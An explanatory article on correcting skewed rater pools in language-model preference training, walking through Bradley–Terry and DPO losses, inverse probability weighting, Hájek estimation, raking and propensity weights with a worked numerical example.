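# Weighting human raters by inverse inclusion probability in preference training

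## Rater pools and preference losses

To teach a large language model what counts as a good answer, developers show people two or more answers to the same request, record which one each person prefers, and adjust the model to give more answers of the kind people chose. Each person making these choices is a *rater*, and everyone whose choices end up in the training data forms the *rater pool*. Developers don't draw this pool at random from the public, so it usually overrepresents some groups and underrepresents others.

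Survey statisticians have a standard remedy for the same defect in their samples, called inverse probability weighting. They weight each sampled person in proportion to one divided by that person's inclusion probability, the chance of being sampled. People from groups that recruiters rarely reached then count for more than people from groups they reached easily. In preference training, each rater's weight would multiply that rater's part of the *preference loss*, the quantity that training minimises when it fits a model to comparisons.

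### How a comparison becomes a training signal

A language model is first trained to predict the next word in text, mostly from the web, and at that stage it reproduces whatever patterns the text contains, including abusive ones. Developers usually train it next on example answers written by people. Writing ideal answers is slow, though, and for something like tone there may be no single ideal answer. People find it much easier to compare two answers, as Liu, Shi and Sun note in *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2026), a survey of the field's statistics. Reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF) trains on these comparisons.

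In *Training a Helpful and Harmless Assistant with Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, Bai and colleagues (2022) at Anthropic had raters chat with a model and, at each turn, pick the more helpful and honest of two responses. Raters could also mark how strongly they preferred their choice. Bai and colleagues discarded the comparisons with the weakest preferences and treated the rest as simple choices of equal weight. In *Training language models to follow instructions with human feedback*, Ouyang and colleagues (2022) at OpenAI had raters rank between four and nine responses at a time for InstructGPT, the forerunner of ChatGPT. A ranking of nine responses contains 36 pairs.

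The comparisons then serve to train a *reward model*, usually a language model with a new last layer that outputs a single number. For a prompt $x$ and a response $y$ it returns a score $r(x,y)$. The standard link between scores and choices is the Bradley–Terry formula, which dates from 1952:

$$P(\text{a rater prefers response 1}) = \sigma\big(r(x,y_1)-r(x,y_2)\big), \qquad \sigma(z)=\frac{1}{1+e^{-z}}$$

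Here $\sigma$ is the logistic function, which maps any number to a value between 0 and 1. Equal scores give a probability of 50%, a lead of one point gives 73%, and a lead of two points gives 88%. The probability depends only on the difference between the scores, so adding ten to every score doesn't change it.

For a dataset of $N$ comparisons, write $y^w$ for the response the rater chose and $y^l$ for the other one. The usual loss is

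$$L = -\frac{1}{N}\sum_{j=1}^{N}\log \sigma\big(r(x_j,y_j^w)-r(x_j,y_j^l)\big)$$

Each term is small when the chosen response scores well above the other and large when it scores well below. Once the reward model fits the choices, reinforcement learning trains the language model to write responses that score well, with a penalty for moving too far from the starting model.

Direct preference optimisation (DPO), which Rafailov and colleagues introduced in 2023, drops the separate reward model and trains the language model on the comparisons directly. It uses the fact that a language model $\pi$ which maximises reward minus a penalty of strength $\beta$ for departing from a reference model $\pi_{\text{ref}}$ already fixes the reward of each response, as $\beta\log\frac{\pi(y\mid x)}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(y\mid x)}$ plus a term that is the same for every response to the prompt. Subtracting one response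 from the other cancels that term, and the Bradley–Terry formula then gives the DPO loss:

$$L_{\text{DPO}} = -\frac{1}{N}\sum_{j=1}^{N}\log \sigma\left(\beta\log\frac{\pi(y_j^w\mid x_j)}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(y_j^w\mid x_j)}-\beta\log\frac{\pi(y_j^l\mid x_j)}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(y_j^l\mid x_j)}\right)$$

### How much each rater counts

Both losses average over comparisons, and neither includes a variable for the rater. This amounts to assuming that the same probability model generates every label, no matter who supplies it. Liu and colleagues state this assumption explicitly and warn that ignoring real differences between raters can bias the reward estimates and leave the final model poorly aligned with the population its developers had in mind.

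Sorting the sum by person shows how influence falls out. Let rater $i$ supply $N_i$ comparisons, and let $L_i$ be the average loss over those comparisons alone. Then

$$L = \sum_{i}\frac{N_i}{N}\,L_i$$

A rater's share of the loss is their share of the comparisons, so people who were not recruited have no share. The unit of counting depends on the set-up. Ouyang and colleagues, for instance, divide the loss for each ranking by its number of pairs, so a ranking of nine responses has no more weight than a ranking of four. A rater who ranks twice as many prompts still has twice the weight.

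Suppose a pool has 80 raters from group A and 20 from group B, while the population is half A and half B. Every rater compares the same two responses to a prompt. *Cultivating Pluralism In Algorithmic Monoculture* (Zhang, Milli and colleagues, 2025) gives the example of a user who writes that they are struggling with a loss, where one reply offers secular comfort and the other appeals to the user's faith. Suppose that 70% of A and 20% of B prefer the secular reply (response 1). Then 56 A raters and 4 B raters choose it, or 60% of the pool, compared with 45% of the population.

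The loss is lowest when the predicted probability equals the observed share, so the pool produces a reward gap of $\log(0.60/0.40)\approx 0.41$ in favour of response 1. A balanced pool would have produced a gap of $\log(0.45/0.55)\approx -0.20$, so a reward model that fits the original pool perfectly gives the higher score to the response that most of the population likes less.

Unequal workloads can make this worse. If each A rater labels 40 such comparisons and each B rater labels 10, group A supplies 3,200 of the 3,400 comparisons and the share for response 1 rises to 67%. Bai and colleagues found that roughly 20 of their crowdworkers had produced about 80% of the data, or about 4% of the loss each. Stanford's *Whose?*, a textbook chapter on the value choices in preference learning, treats the dominance of high-volume annotators as a general pattern in RLHF. This part of the problem is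 easy to fix. Sana, Wu and Wells (2026), in *Democratic Preference Alignment via Sortition-Weighted RLHF*, divide each rater's summed loss by $N_i$, on the principle of "one person, one voice". In the example, this brings the share back from 67% to 60%, but no lower, because the pool still has four A raters for every B rater.

Weighting raters matters only if they disagree. InstructGPT's raters agreed with one another 72.6% of the time. At Anthropic, researchers and crowdworkers agreed on only about 63% of comparisons, compared with the 50% expected by chance. Some of this disagreement must come from carelessness or from pairs of responses that are similar in quality, and an agreement rate cannot separate these causes from differences in values.

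### How developers find raters

Much of the early data came from crowdwork platforms such as MTurk, where people take on small paid tasks. Bai and colleagues invited US-based MTurk workers with a "master" qualification, kept a list of those whose conversations looked sophisticated and varied, and hired others through the freelance site Upwork. OpenAI hired about 40 contractors for InstructGPT through Upwork and the data company Scale AI, after a screening test. *Decoding Alignment* (Chalkidis, 2025), an audit of the public documentation for six model families, reports that the test mainly measured whether candidates agreed with the developers about which content was sensitive and which responses were better. So OpenAI chose its raters partly for the preferences they would later record.

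Other projects use volunteers. OpenAssistant, an open-source chatbot dataset project, surveyed its contributors through the chat service Discord and got 270 replies. *OpenAssistant Conversations* (2023) reports that the respondents were largely male but varied in education, and acknowledges that a call on Discord reaches people who are already active there. Companies also gather choices from their own customers by showing two responses side by side in the product, as Lambert describes in the textbook *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*.

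The resulting pools differ demographically from any national population and from each other. Chalkidis collects the figures. Among InstructGPT's raters, 53% were in Southeast Asia and 17% in the United States, three quarters were under 35, and about 90% had an undergraduate or master's degree. Anthropic's early raters all lived in the United States; 68% were White, about 80% were 45 or younger, and more than 70% had a degree. Thoppilan and colleagues (2022) found that people aged 25 to 34 were overrepresented among the raters for Google's dialogue model LaMDA. They thought this unsurprising given how they had sourced the raters, and suggested that future work try broader recruiting or "some type of statistical estimation", which would include inverse probability weighting.

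Such skews come from who becomes a rater and how much each rater works. A rater needs an account on the right platform, usually good English, and free time they are willing to sell at the going rate, which attracts different people in different countries. A screening test removes some applicants, and raters who enjoy the work or need the money do more of it.

These figures are also old, and outsiders cannot say how skewed the current pools are. Chalkidis found no further information about raters for GPT-4 and later OpenAI models, and only general statements about data work platforms for later Claude models. Anthropic's system card for Claude Opus 4.8, in an excerpt that ConductAtlas reproduces, is no more specific. It describes platforms that engage workers who help through "preference selection", among other tasks. Lambert writes that as of 2026 no open model has come with fully open human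 preference data and an account of how its makers collected it, and that the balance between human and AI-generated preferences in the latest models is unknown.

Published data can't be used for reweighting if it isn't broken down by rater. Anthropic's public dataset, which has 169,352 comparisons from 115 raters by Zhang and colleagues' count, lacks this breakdown. Zhang and colleagues' own dataset, Community Alignment, includes it and covers 3,603 raters in five countries, with a median of 67 comparisons each.

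### Whose opinions the scores match

Finished reward models fit some groups better than others. Elle (2025), in *Reward Model Perspectives*, tested seven open reward models on 493 multiple-choice questions from American opinion surveys, with recorded answers from 60 demographic groups. Elle had each model score every possible answer, converted the scores into percentages, and measured how far these were from each group's percentages. How closely the scores matched people in general depended mostly on which model was tested. On a second dataset, PRISM, which records raters' demographics alongside their ratings, the match with all respondents combined ranged from 0.73 to 0.93, where 1 is perfect.

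The order of the groups was much more consistent. If the seven models had leaned in unrelated directions, every group would have had about the same average rank. A Friedman test rejected that possibility (statistic 295.7, p < 0.001), and the models' rankings of the groups had an average correlation of 0.67. The correlation was 0.91 for income groups but close to zero for US citizens versus non-citizens. The models best matched people from the American South and people with less formal education.

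That last result is surprising given rater pools in which most people had degrees. Elle did not link the pattern to the raters, and at least one of the seven models was trained partly on AI feedback. The measure may also bias the result. If a reward model scores all answers about the same, it yields a nearly even spread, which will look close to that of a divided group. The study therefore gives good evidence that the match differs by group, but poor evidence of why. Elle gathered most of the data in the third quarter of 2024, and newer reward models may behave differently.

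Zhang and colleagues studied language models rather than reward models, but they had much better human data, from 15,000 people in nationally representative samples from the United States, France, Italy, Brazil and India. Participants chose among four responses to everyday prompts, and the researchers placed each person on two scales, one from traditional to secular values and one from an emphasis on security to an emphasis on self-expression. People in every country varied widely on both scales. The English answers of 21 leading models were almost entirely secular and self-expressive, and their range covered only 41% of the human scores. When a model wrote four responses to a prompt, on average only 15% of the sets contained even one that leaned traditional. Weighting raters cannot fix this, because raters can choose only from the responses they are shown.

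### Target population and inclusion probability

A rater pool is skewed relative to a *target population*, the group of people whose preferences the developer wants the training objective to reflect. Sana and colleagues take US adults as the target, while Google's researchers had in mind the users of their product, who have a different age profile. Choosing the target is a value judgement, and statistical methods can be applied only after someone has made it.

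Some developers may not want their raters to represent a population. *Three Models of RLHF Annotation* (Coyne, 2026) distinguishes the roles a rater can play. If raters extend the designers' own judgement, the best rater is the one who answers as the designers would. If they supply evidence about a fact, such as whether an output is true, expertise matters more than representativeness. It matters that raters resemble a community only when they stand in for it, either as a poll of its views or as a kind of small legislature with authority to decide. Reweighting raters by age and religion therefore makes sense when they judge replies to a grieving user, but very little sense when they judge answers to an arithmetic question.

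*Inclusion probability* is the chance that a given person ends up in the sample, so it depends on which sample is meant. Suppose the population in the example is a town of 10,000, with 5,000 people in each group. If everyone within a group was equally likely to be recruited, a resident from group A had a 80/5,000, or 1.6%, chance of joining the rater pool, and a resident from group B had a 20/5,000, or 0.4%, chance. Now suppose the developer draws lots within the pool to form a panel of 40, with 20 raters from each group. Each A rater has a 20/80, or 25%, chance of joining the panel, and each B rater has a 100% chance. Group A, which was easier to recruit, therefore has the higher inclusion probability for the pool but the lower one for the panel. Sana and colleagues use panel probabilities, which they can compute exactly because they design the lottery. Pool probabilities have to be estimated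 because people don't join the pool by lottery.

A developer wants the average of $L_i$ over a whole target population but has only a sum over the people who became raters, in which those who rate most count most. Dividing each rater's contribution by their probability of joining the pool would correct this on average, but nobody knows those probabilities. The developer must estimate them from a few recorded traits, such as age and education, and assume that raters with given traits want the same things as people with those traits who never signed up. The scarcest raters get the largest weights, so a few people can account for much of the loss, and a network with billions of parameters may not respond to weights as a survey average does. Even a perfect correction would give only an average. In the town of 10,000, that average favours response 2, which 70% of group A did not want.

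## From a skewed pool to a representative loss

### What the unweighted loss estimates

Number the people in the target population from 1 to $M$. For a model with parameters $\theta$, let $L_i(\theta)$ be person $i$'s mean loss over the comparisons they supplied, or would have supplied if someone had recruited them. The developer would like to minimise the average over everyone:

$$L_{\text{pop}}(\theta)=\frac{1}{M}\sum_{i=1}^{M}L_i(\theta)$$

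Each person counts once, however much they label. *Judging with Confidence* (2025), a paper on calibrating AI judges, defines the target for a single pair of responses the same way, as the probability of preferring one response, averaged over people drawn from the population. If the raters are drawn at random, their unweighted average is correct in expectation and gets more precise as raters are added. With 100 random raters from the town in the example, where 45% prefer response 1, the standard error would be about five percentage points.

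Recruiting doesn't work like a random draw. Let $p_i$ be the probability that person $i$ joins the rater pool, and $\bar p$ the average of these probabilities over the population. Person $i$'s loss then enters the pool's total with probability $p_i$, so as the pool grows, its plain average settles on

$$\frac{\sum_{i} p_i L_i}{\sum_{i} p_i}=L_{\text{pop}}+\operatorname{cov}\!\left(\frac{p_i}{\bar p},\,L_i\right)$$

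where the covariance runs over the whole population. Miratrix, Sekhon and colleagues (2017), in *Worth Weighting?*, derive the same expression for the error in an unweighted survey experiment. The error is zero when the chance of joining is unrelated to the outcome, so a skewed pool does no harm on prompts where the groups agree.

In the town, an A resident had a 1.6% chance of joining and a B resident 0.4%, which is 1.6 and 0.4 times the average of 1%. The formula works for the share choosing response 1 as well as for the loss. Group A is 25 points above the town's 45% and group B is 25 points below it, so the covariance is

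$$\tfrac12(0.6)(0.25)+\tfrac12(-0.6)(-0.25)=0.15$$

That is the whole gap between the pool's 60% and the town's 45%. Recruiting ten times as many raters through the same channels would leave the same 15-point gap.

### Dividing by the inclusion probability

The remedy is to divide each rater's loss by that rater's probability of joining the pool:

$$\hat L_{\text{HT}}(\theta)=\frac{1}{M}\sum_{i\,\in\,\text{pool}}\frac{L_i(\theta)}{p_i}$$

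This is the Horvitz–Thompson estimator, from Horvitz and Thompson (1952), *A Generalization of Sampling Without Replacement From a Finite Universe*. To see why it works, let $R_i$ equal 1 if person $i$ joins the pool and 0 otherwise. The sum over the pool is then a sum over the whole population in which each term carries a factor $R_i$. Only $R_i$ is random, and its expected value is $p_i$, so

$$\mathbb{E}\big[\hat L_{\text{HT}}\big]=\frac{1}{M}\sum_{i=1}^{M}\frac{\mathbb{E}[R_i]}{p_i}\,L_i=\frac{1}{M}\sum_{i=1}^{M}L_i=L_{\text{pop}}$$

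The probabilities cancel for each person. The proof doesn't assume that people join independently, so it still holds if raters bring in their friends. But every $p_i$ must be above zero, because someone who could never have joined has $R_i=0$ in every possible pool, and no weight on the other raters can put that person's loss back into the sum.

In the town, each A rater gets a weight of 1/0.016, or 62.5, and each B rater gets a weight of 1/0.004, or 250. The 80 A raters now represent 5,000 people, and the 20 B raters represent the other 5,000. The 56 A raters who chose response 1 represent 3,500 residents, and the 4 B raters who chose it represent 1,000. The total is 4,500 out of 10,000, which is the correct 45%.

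The expectation averages over all the pools that the same recruiting could have produced, so the weighted loss from any single pool can differ from the population's loss. Because the identity holds at every fixed value of $\theta$, it also holds for the gradient, the direction of steepest change that training follows, so the weighted gradient equals the population's gradient on average. The fitted model has no such exact guarantee, because a reward gap is the logarithm of the odds, a curved function of the share. The average gap over many possible pools therefore differs slightly from the gap at the average share, but the difference shrinks as the pool grows.

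### Dividing by the sum of the weights

The Horvitz–Thompson formula needs the population size and each rater's actual probability of joining. A developer might have good reason to think that A residents were four times as likely to join as B residents, yet have no idea whether the figures were 1.6% and 0.4% or a tenth of that. The self-normalised form, or Hájek estimator, needs only the ratio:

$$\hat L_{\text{H}}(\theta)=\frac{\sum_{i\in\text{pool}} w_i L_i(\theta)}{\sum_{i\in\text{pool}} w_i},\qquad w_i\propto\frac{1}{p_i}$$

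Multiplying every weight by the same constant changes the numerator and the denominator equally, so weights of 62.5 and 250 give the same answer as 1 and 4. Miratrix and colleagues use the scale $w_i=\bar p/p_i$, on which a weight of 1 means that a person represents only themselves. On that scale, an A rater's weight is 0.625 and a B rater's is 2.5. Dividing each group's share of the population by its share of the pool gives the same weights (0.5/0.8 and 0.5/0.2) and is often easier.

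The Hájek form also usually varies less from sample to sample. Suppose recruiting happened to bring in 30 B raters instead of 20, with the same split of opinion, so that 6 of them choose response 1. The Horvitz–Thompson weights then add up to 12,500 people in a town of 10,000. The estimated shares are 50% for response 1 and 75% for response 2, which is impossible because they total 125%. The Hájek form divides by 12,500 instead of 10,000 and gives 40% and 60%, each five percentage points from the true share.

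*The Circus Example*, a story by the statistician D. Basu, gives an extreme case of the problem. A circus owner wants to estimate the total weight of 50 elephants by weighing one. The circus statistician insists on a random draw, but gives an elephant of middling size a 99/100 chance of selection and splits the rest equally among the other 49. If the middling elephant is drawn, the Horvitz–Thompson estimate of the total is 100/99 of its weight. If the big elephant Jumbo is drawn, the estimate is 4,900 times Jumbo's weight. The expected value of the estimate is exactly the right total, but every possible estimate is useless. The Hájek estimate is 50 times the weight of whichever elephant is drawn, which is the calculation the owner had originally planned.

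Self-normalising introduces a small bias, because the estimate is now a ratio of two random quantities. When people join independently, Miratrix and colleagues put the bias at roughly minus the covariance between outcome and weight, divided by the expected size of the pool. In the town, the covariance between choosing response 1 and the weight is about −0.23, so with 100 raters the bias is about +0.0023, or 0.23 percentage points, compared with an error of 15 points for the unweighted average. With 1,000 raters the bias would fall to about 0.02 points.

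The Hájek estimate does not always have the lower variance. Khan and Ugander (2021), in *Adaptive normalization for IPW estimation*, find that its advantage depends on how outcomes and inclusion probabilities are correlated. If the people who are easiest to recruit also have the highest losses, the advantage shrinks and can disappear.

The choice between the Horvitz–Thompson and Hájek losses matters less in training than in a survey. On a given pool, the two losses differ only by the factor $\frac{1}{M}\sum_{i\in\text{pool}} 1/p_i$, which doesn't depend on $\theta$, so the same model minimises both. In the case with 30 B raters, a reward model that minimised the Horvitz–Thompson loss would predict a share of 0.50/(0.50 + 0.75), or 40%, the same as the Hájek figure. The factor does change the size of each training step and the balance between the preference loss and any separate penalty. Dividing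 by the sum of the weights keeps both on the usual scale, though training on small batches complicates this.

### How weighting changes the preferred response

With the Hájek weights in place, the effect on a reward model is easy to follow. Let $d=r(x,y_1)-r(x,y_2)$ be the reward gap between the two replies to the grieving user. In group A, 56 raters chose response 1 and 24 chose response 2; in group B, the numbers were 4 and 16. The weighted counts are

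$$56(0.625)+4(2.5)=45,\qquad 24(0.625)+16(2.5)=55$$

so the weighted Bradley–Terry loss is

$$L_w(d)=-0.45\log\sigma(d)-0.55\log\sigma(-d)$$

The weighted loss has slope $\sigma(d)-0.45$, which is zero at $d\approx-0.20$, the gap that a balanced pool would have produced. The unweighted loss has slope $\sigma(d)-0.60$ and its minimum at $d\approx+0.41$. The weights therefore reverse the ranking, and the reward model scores the religious reply above the secular one.

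The two losses push the model in opposite directions from the first step. If the model starts with equal scores for the two replies, $\sigma(d)=0.5$, so the unweighted slope is −0.10 and the weighted slope is +0.05. Gradient descent moves against the slope, so training on the unweighted loss raises the gap $d$, while training on the weighted loss lowers it. The town's average loss is 0.693 at equal scores, and the lowest possible value is 0.688. Fitting the model to the raw pool raises this loss to 0.734, so on this prompt unweighted training is worse for the town than no training.

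A developer can get the same loss by copying data instead of changing the training code. *Aligning NLP Models with Target Population Perspectives using PAIR* (Eckman, Ma and colleagues, 2025) does this for classifiers of offensive language. Its simulated pool is two-thirds type A and one-third type B, and its population is half and half, so the weights are 0.75 and 1.5. Multiplying both by 4/3 gives 1 and 2, so every type B annotation is included twice. In the town, each comparison from a B rater would appear four times. Data can only be copied a whole number of times, so most sets of weights would require some rounding.

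### Weighting people and counting comparisons

So far every rater has contributed one mean loss, $L_i$, however many comparisons lie behind it. Writing out that mean shows two separate corrections at work. If $\ell_j$ is the loss on comparison $j$ and $N_i$ is the number of comparisons that rater $i$ supplied, the weighted preference loss is

$$L_w(\theta)=\frac{1}{\sum_{i\in\text{pool}} w_i}\sum_{i\in\text{pool}} w_i\,\frac{1}{N_i}\sum_{j\,\text{by}\,i}\ell_j(\theta)$$

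Each comparison thus has a weight proportional to $w_i/N_i$. Either the reward-model loss or the DPO loss can take the place of $\ell_j$.

Dividing by $N_i$ corrects for differences in how many ratings each person gave, and a developer needs only data broken down by rater to do this. The factor $w_i$ compensates for people who never joined the pool, which requires outside information about who they are.

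The earlier variant of the example, in which each A rater labels 40 comparisons and each B rater labels 10, shows what happens when a developer applies only one of them:

| Correction | Weight of one comparison, A : B | Group A's share of total weight | Share for response 1 | Reward gap |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 1 : 1 | 94% | 67% | +0.71 |
| Divide by $N_i$ only | 1 : 4 | 80% | 60% | +0.41 |
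| Weight by $w_i$ only | 1 : 4 | 80% | 60% | +0.41 |
| Both | 1 : 16 | 50% | 45% | −0.20 |

The two middle rows match only because, in this example, there are four times as many A raters and each does four times as much work. Neither correction alone changes which response wins. A developer who computed perfect population weights but applied them to comparisons instead of people would still train the model to prefer the secular reply.

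How much the division by $N_i$ matters depends on whether busy raters differ from the rest. Ghafouri, Choi and colleagues (2026), in *Position*, studied raters who gave inconsistent scores to similar content. Across 44 such cases, the average difference between a rater's two scores was 34.96 points on a 100-point scale when every case counted equally, and 33.17 when every rater counted equally. The change is small, and it comes from a small set of cases selected for inconsistency. It also concerns how reliable raters are rather than which responses they like.

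Dividing by $N_i$ follows from the choice to define the target, $L_{\text{pop}}$, as an average over people. A company that wanted its heaviest users to have more say could instead define the target as an average over conversations, and would then weight each person by how much they use the product.

The loss that Sana and colleagues use has the same two factors, but they multiply by an inclusion probability where the Horvitz–Thompson formula divides by one, because theirs is a rater's chance of being drawn from the pool onto a representative panel. If $q_i$ is that chance and the panel has $k$ members, the panel's mean loss, averaged over all the panels the lottery could draw, is

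$$\mathbb{E}\left[\frac1k\sum_{i\in\text{panel}}L_i\right]=\frac1k\sum_{i\in\text{pool}}q_i\,L_i$$

by the same argument as before. Weighting every rater by $q_i$ therefore gives the loss of an average panel without discarding anyone's data. For the panel of 40 in the example, the ratio of $q_i$ between A and B raters is 1 to 4, which is also the ratio of 0.625 to 2.5. Multiplying by the panel probability and dividing by the pool probability come to the same thing here. Dividing by the panel probability would be a serious mistake: it would give A raters four times the weight of B raters and push the share for response 1 up to 67%. With quotas on several traits at once, the panel probabilities also depend on how the lottery works, and the two sets of weights need not agree.

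### From survey sampling to machine learning

*Optimal Control Variates for Survey Sampling and Causal Inference* (Zhao, 2026) traces the basic idea to Hansen and Hurwitz, who suggested in 1943 that if a survey is less likely to observe a certain type of unit, each one it does observe should count for more. Horvitz and Thompson then gave a general method for samples drawn without replacement and with unequal selection probabilities. They intended it for surveys whose designers set those probabilities, but nobody sets them for a rater pool.

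Researchers who estimate averages by computer simulation arrived at the same arithmetic at about the same time. Their method, importance sampling, draws from a convenient distribution and multiplies each result by the ratio of the desired probability to the actual one. For raters with recorded traits $a$, such as age and religion, it reads

$$\mathbb{E}_{\text{population}}[L]=\mathbb{E}_{\text{pool}}\left[\frac{P_{\text{population}}(a)}{P_{\text{pool}}(a)}\,L\right]$$

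In the town, the ratio is 0.5/0.8 for group A and 0.5/0.2 for group B. Khan and Ugander point out that the Horvitz–Thompson estimator is the same as the importance sampling estimator, and the Hájek estimator is the same as the self-normalised importance sampling estimator.

Machine learning researchers adopted the idea for models whose training data differ from the data they are used on. Kimura and Hino (2024), in *A Short Survey on Importance Weighting for Machine Learning*, credit Shimodaira (2000) with minimising a training loss weighted by this ratio. Zadrozny (2004) considered training sets that some examples are more likely to enter than others, and weighted each example by the overall chance of selection divided by the chance for examples with the same features, which is again $\bar p/p_i$. Zadrozny's proof requires that, among examples with the same features, selection doesn't depend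 on the label. For raters, this means that people with the same recorded traits must be equally likely to join the pool regardless of which response they prefer.

Weights matter more in preference training than in Shimodaira's setting. Shimodaira assumed that the relation between input and label stays the same and only the mix of inputs changes. A model flexible enough to learn that relation everywhere would eventually get it right without weights. A standard reward model has no input for the rater, so the relation it has to learn differs between the pool and the town. A larger network or more data from the same pool would only bring the prediction closer to the pool's 60%.

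## Where the weights come from

Nobody sets the probability $p_i$ that a volunteer joins the rater pool, so a developer has to estimate it from raters' recorded traits or find another quantity proportional to $1/p_i$.

### Post-stratification

The simplest method compares two head counts. Post-stratification divides the population into groups that don't overlap, then counts the people and the raters in each. Suppose group $g$ contains $M_g$ of the population's $M$ people and $n_g$ of the pool's $n$ raters. Every rater in the group then gets the weight

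$$w_g=\frac{M_g/M}{n_g/n}$$

The weight $w_g$ is an inverse probability weight with an estimated probability. If everyone in a group was equally likely to join, the natural estimate of that probability is the group's recruitment rate, $n_g/M_g$. Its inverse, $M_g/n_g$, differs from $w_g$ only by the constant factor $n/M$, which cancels in the self-normalised loss. In the town, $w_g$ is again 0.625 for A raters and 2.5 for B raters.

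The population counts usually come from official statistics or a large survey. The pool counts, as Eckman and colleagues point out, probably have to come from the raters, so a developer who never asked raters about their religion can't weight by it.

A second trait makes the population counts harder to find. Suppose 60 of the 80 A raters and 10 of the 20 B raters have a degree, compared with 40% of each group in the town. There are now four groups. In both A and B, people with a degree make up 20% of the town and people without one make up 30%. Post-stratification gives a weight of 0.33 to A raters with a degree, 1.5 to A raters without one, 2 to B raters with a degree and 3 to B raters without one.

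To compute these weights, the developer must know how many residents both belong to group A and have a degree, not just the separate totals. The number of groups also multiplies with every trait. Seven traits with four categories each would make 16,384 groups. Most of these would be empty in any pool of a few thousand raters, and weighting can't make up for a group with no raters.

### Raking and calibration

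Raking needs only the separate totals for each trait. It adjusts the weights to match the first trait's totals, then the second's. If the weights then no longer match the first trait's totals, it adjusts them again. The table shows these steps for the 100 raters, with targets of 50 A and 50 B, and 40 with a degree and 60 without.

| Raters | In the pool | After matching group | After matching education | After repeating until both match |
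|---|---|---|---|---|
| A, degree | 60 | 37.5 | 24 | 26.4 |
| A, no degree | 20 | 12.5 | 20 | 23.6 |
| B, degree | 10 | 25 | 16 | 13.6 |
| B, no degree | 10 | 25 | 40 | 36.4 |

The first step multiplies the A rows by 50/80 and the B rows by 50/20. The weighted pool is then half A and half B, but 62.5 of its 100 members have degrees when only 40 should. The second step therefore multiplies the degree rows by 40/62.5, or 0.64, and the other rows by 60/37.5, or 1.6. This corrects the education totals but leaves group A with 44 members and group B with 56. Stopping here would put the share for response 1 at 42%, three points too low. A second pass brings group A to 49.6, and after a few more the figures converge to those in the last column. Dividing each of those figures by the number of raters in its row of the pool gives the weights: 0.44, 1.18, 1.36 and 3.64.

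The raking weights differ from the post-stratification weights, although both sets match the two totals. Each raking step multiplies the weights of a whole group or a whole education level by one number, so each final weight is a group factor times an education factor. This preserves the pool's association between the traits: the odds of having a degree are three times as high for A raters as for B raters, both before and after raking. The town has no such association, so raking gives A raters with degrees 26.4% of the weight, although A residents with degrees are 20% of the population.

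Pew Research Center's *For Weighting Online Opt-In Samples, What Matters Most?* compared raking with other methods on three surveys that Pew ran in 2016, each with more than 10,000 online volunteers. Pew raked on pairs of demographic traits as well as single traits, which corrects some of the associations between traits that raking on single traits misses. To make sure each combination had respondents, it merged categories, for example combining the two youngest age bands and reducing race to white and non-white.

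Raking is the standard method at Pew Research Center and many other pollsters, partly because the totals can come from different sources. In the United States, the Census Bureau's American Community Survey supplies the totals for age and education. No government survey measures religious affiliation, but a developer can take that total from a private survey and rake to it alongside the others.

Raking is one member of a larger family called calibration. Giordano, Cima and colleagues (2026), in *Locally Equivalent Weights for Multilevel Regression and Poststratification*, describe it as choosing the least uneven weights that bring the sample's averages into line with the population's. For weights that average 1, raking amounts to solving

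$$\min_{w}\ \sum_{i\in\text{pool}} w_i\log w_i\qquad\text{subject to}\qquad \frac1n\sum_{i\in\text{pool}} w_i\,r(a_i)=\text{population average of } r$$

for every chosen function $r$ of a rater's traits $a_i$. If $r$ is 1 for people with a degree and 0 for everyone else, the constraint fixes the share of degree holders. It could equally be age in years, in which case the constraint fixes the average age. The quantity being minimised is zero when all the weights are 1 and rises as they spread out. Other calibration methods measure the spread differently, or permit small mismatches in return for more even weights.

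Giordano and colleagues apply raking to a Twitter survey about what American women did with their surnames when they married. Of 4,364 women married to men, 46% had kept their own name. After raking by age, education, state and decade of marriage, the estimate fell to 26%. Some of the weights exceeded 30. The weights also brought the joint distribution of education and decade of marriage into line with the population's, although raking had used only the separate totals for each trait. This can happen because traits are sometimes associated in the pool much as they are in the population, but a developer needs joint counts for a pair of traits to check.

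None of these calculations uses the raters' answers, so a developer can compute the weights once, before looking at any comparisons, and apply them to every prompt. Computing the weights in advance also makes it harder to adjust them until training produces the preferences the developer wanted.

### Propensity models

Propensity weighting starts from records of individual people. The developer finds a reference survey whose respondents represent the target population and who answered the same questions about themselves as the raters did. After joining the two files and labelling each row with its source, the developer trains a classifier to predict the source from the traits. Let $e(a)$ be the predicted probability that a person with traits $a$ comes from the reference survey. A rater's weight is the corresponding odds:

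$$w_i=\frac{e(a_i)}{1-e(a_i)}$$

To see why, suppose the reference survey has $m$ respondents and the pool has $n$ raters. The joined file then contains about $m\,P_{\text{population}}(a)$ reference rows and $n\,P_{\text{pool}}(a)$ pool rows with traits $a$, so

$$\frac{e(a)}{1-e(a)}\approx\frac{m}{n}\cdot\frac{P_{\text{population}}(a)}{P_{\text{pool}}(a)}$$

The second fraction is the importance-sampling ratio. The first is the same for everyone and disappears when the developer rescales the weights.

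Suppose the reference survey for the town has 1,000 respondents, 500 from each group. Joined to the pool, it supplies 500 of the 580 A rows and 500 of the 520 B rows. The odds that a row comes from the survey are therefore 6.25 for A and 25 for B, and rescaling the weights to sum to 100 across the pool gives 0.625 and 2.5 again. The inverse of the predicted probability of being a *pool* row looks more like dividing by an inclusion probability, but it gives 580/80 and 520/20, or 7.25 and 26, a ratio of 3.6 where it should be 4. The error arises because the joined file contains the raters as well as the reference sample, so its mix is not quite the population's. It shrinks as the reference survey grows.

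Pew Research Center used a random forest as the classifier, which averages the predictions of many decision trees (1,000 in this case). A random forest can find combinations of traits that set volunteers apart without anyone listing them beforehand, but it needs a reference file that records every trait for every person. Pew Research Center had no such file, so it built one, starting from the American Community Survey and using a statistical model to estimate each person's voter registration, religion and politics from other surveys.

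Propensity weighting takes more effort than raking but never beat it in Pew Research Center's tests. With demographic traits alone, the estimated bias was 7.7 percentage points after either method. With political traits added, the bias after propensity weighting fell from 6.7 points with samples of 2,000 to 6.4 with samples of 8,000, probably because a random forest can learn finer distinctions from more data. Propensity weights don't make the pool match any total exactly, so a developer can rake afterwards. In Pew's tests, using methods in sequence removed slightly more bias than any method did alone. For a pool of a few hundred or a few thousand raters, raking is the sensible place to start.

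### A lottery over panels

Pew also tried matching, which finds the most similar volunteer for each person in a reference sample and discards the rest. Organisers of citizens' assemblies also want a representative subset of a skewed pool, but they choose it by lot.

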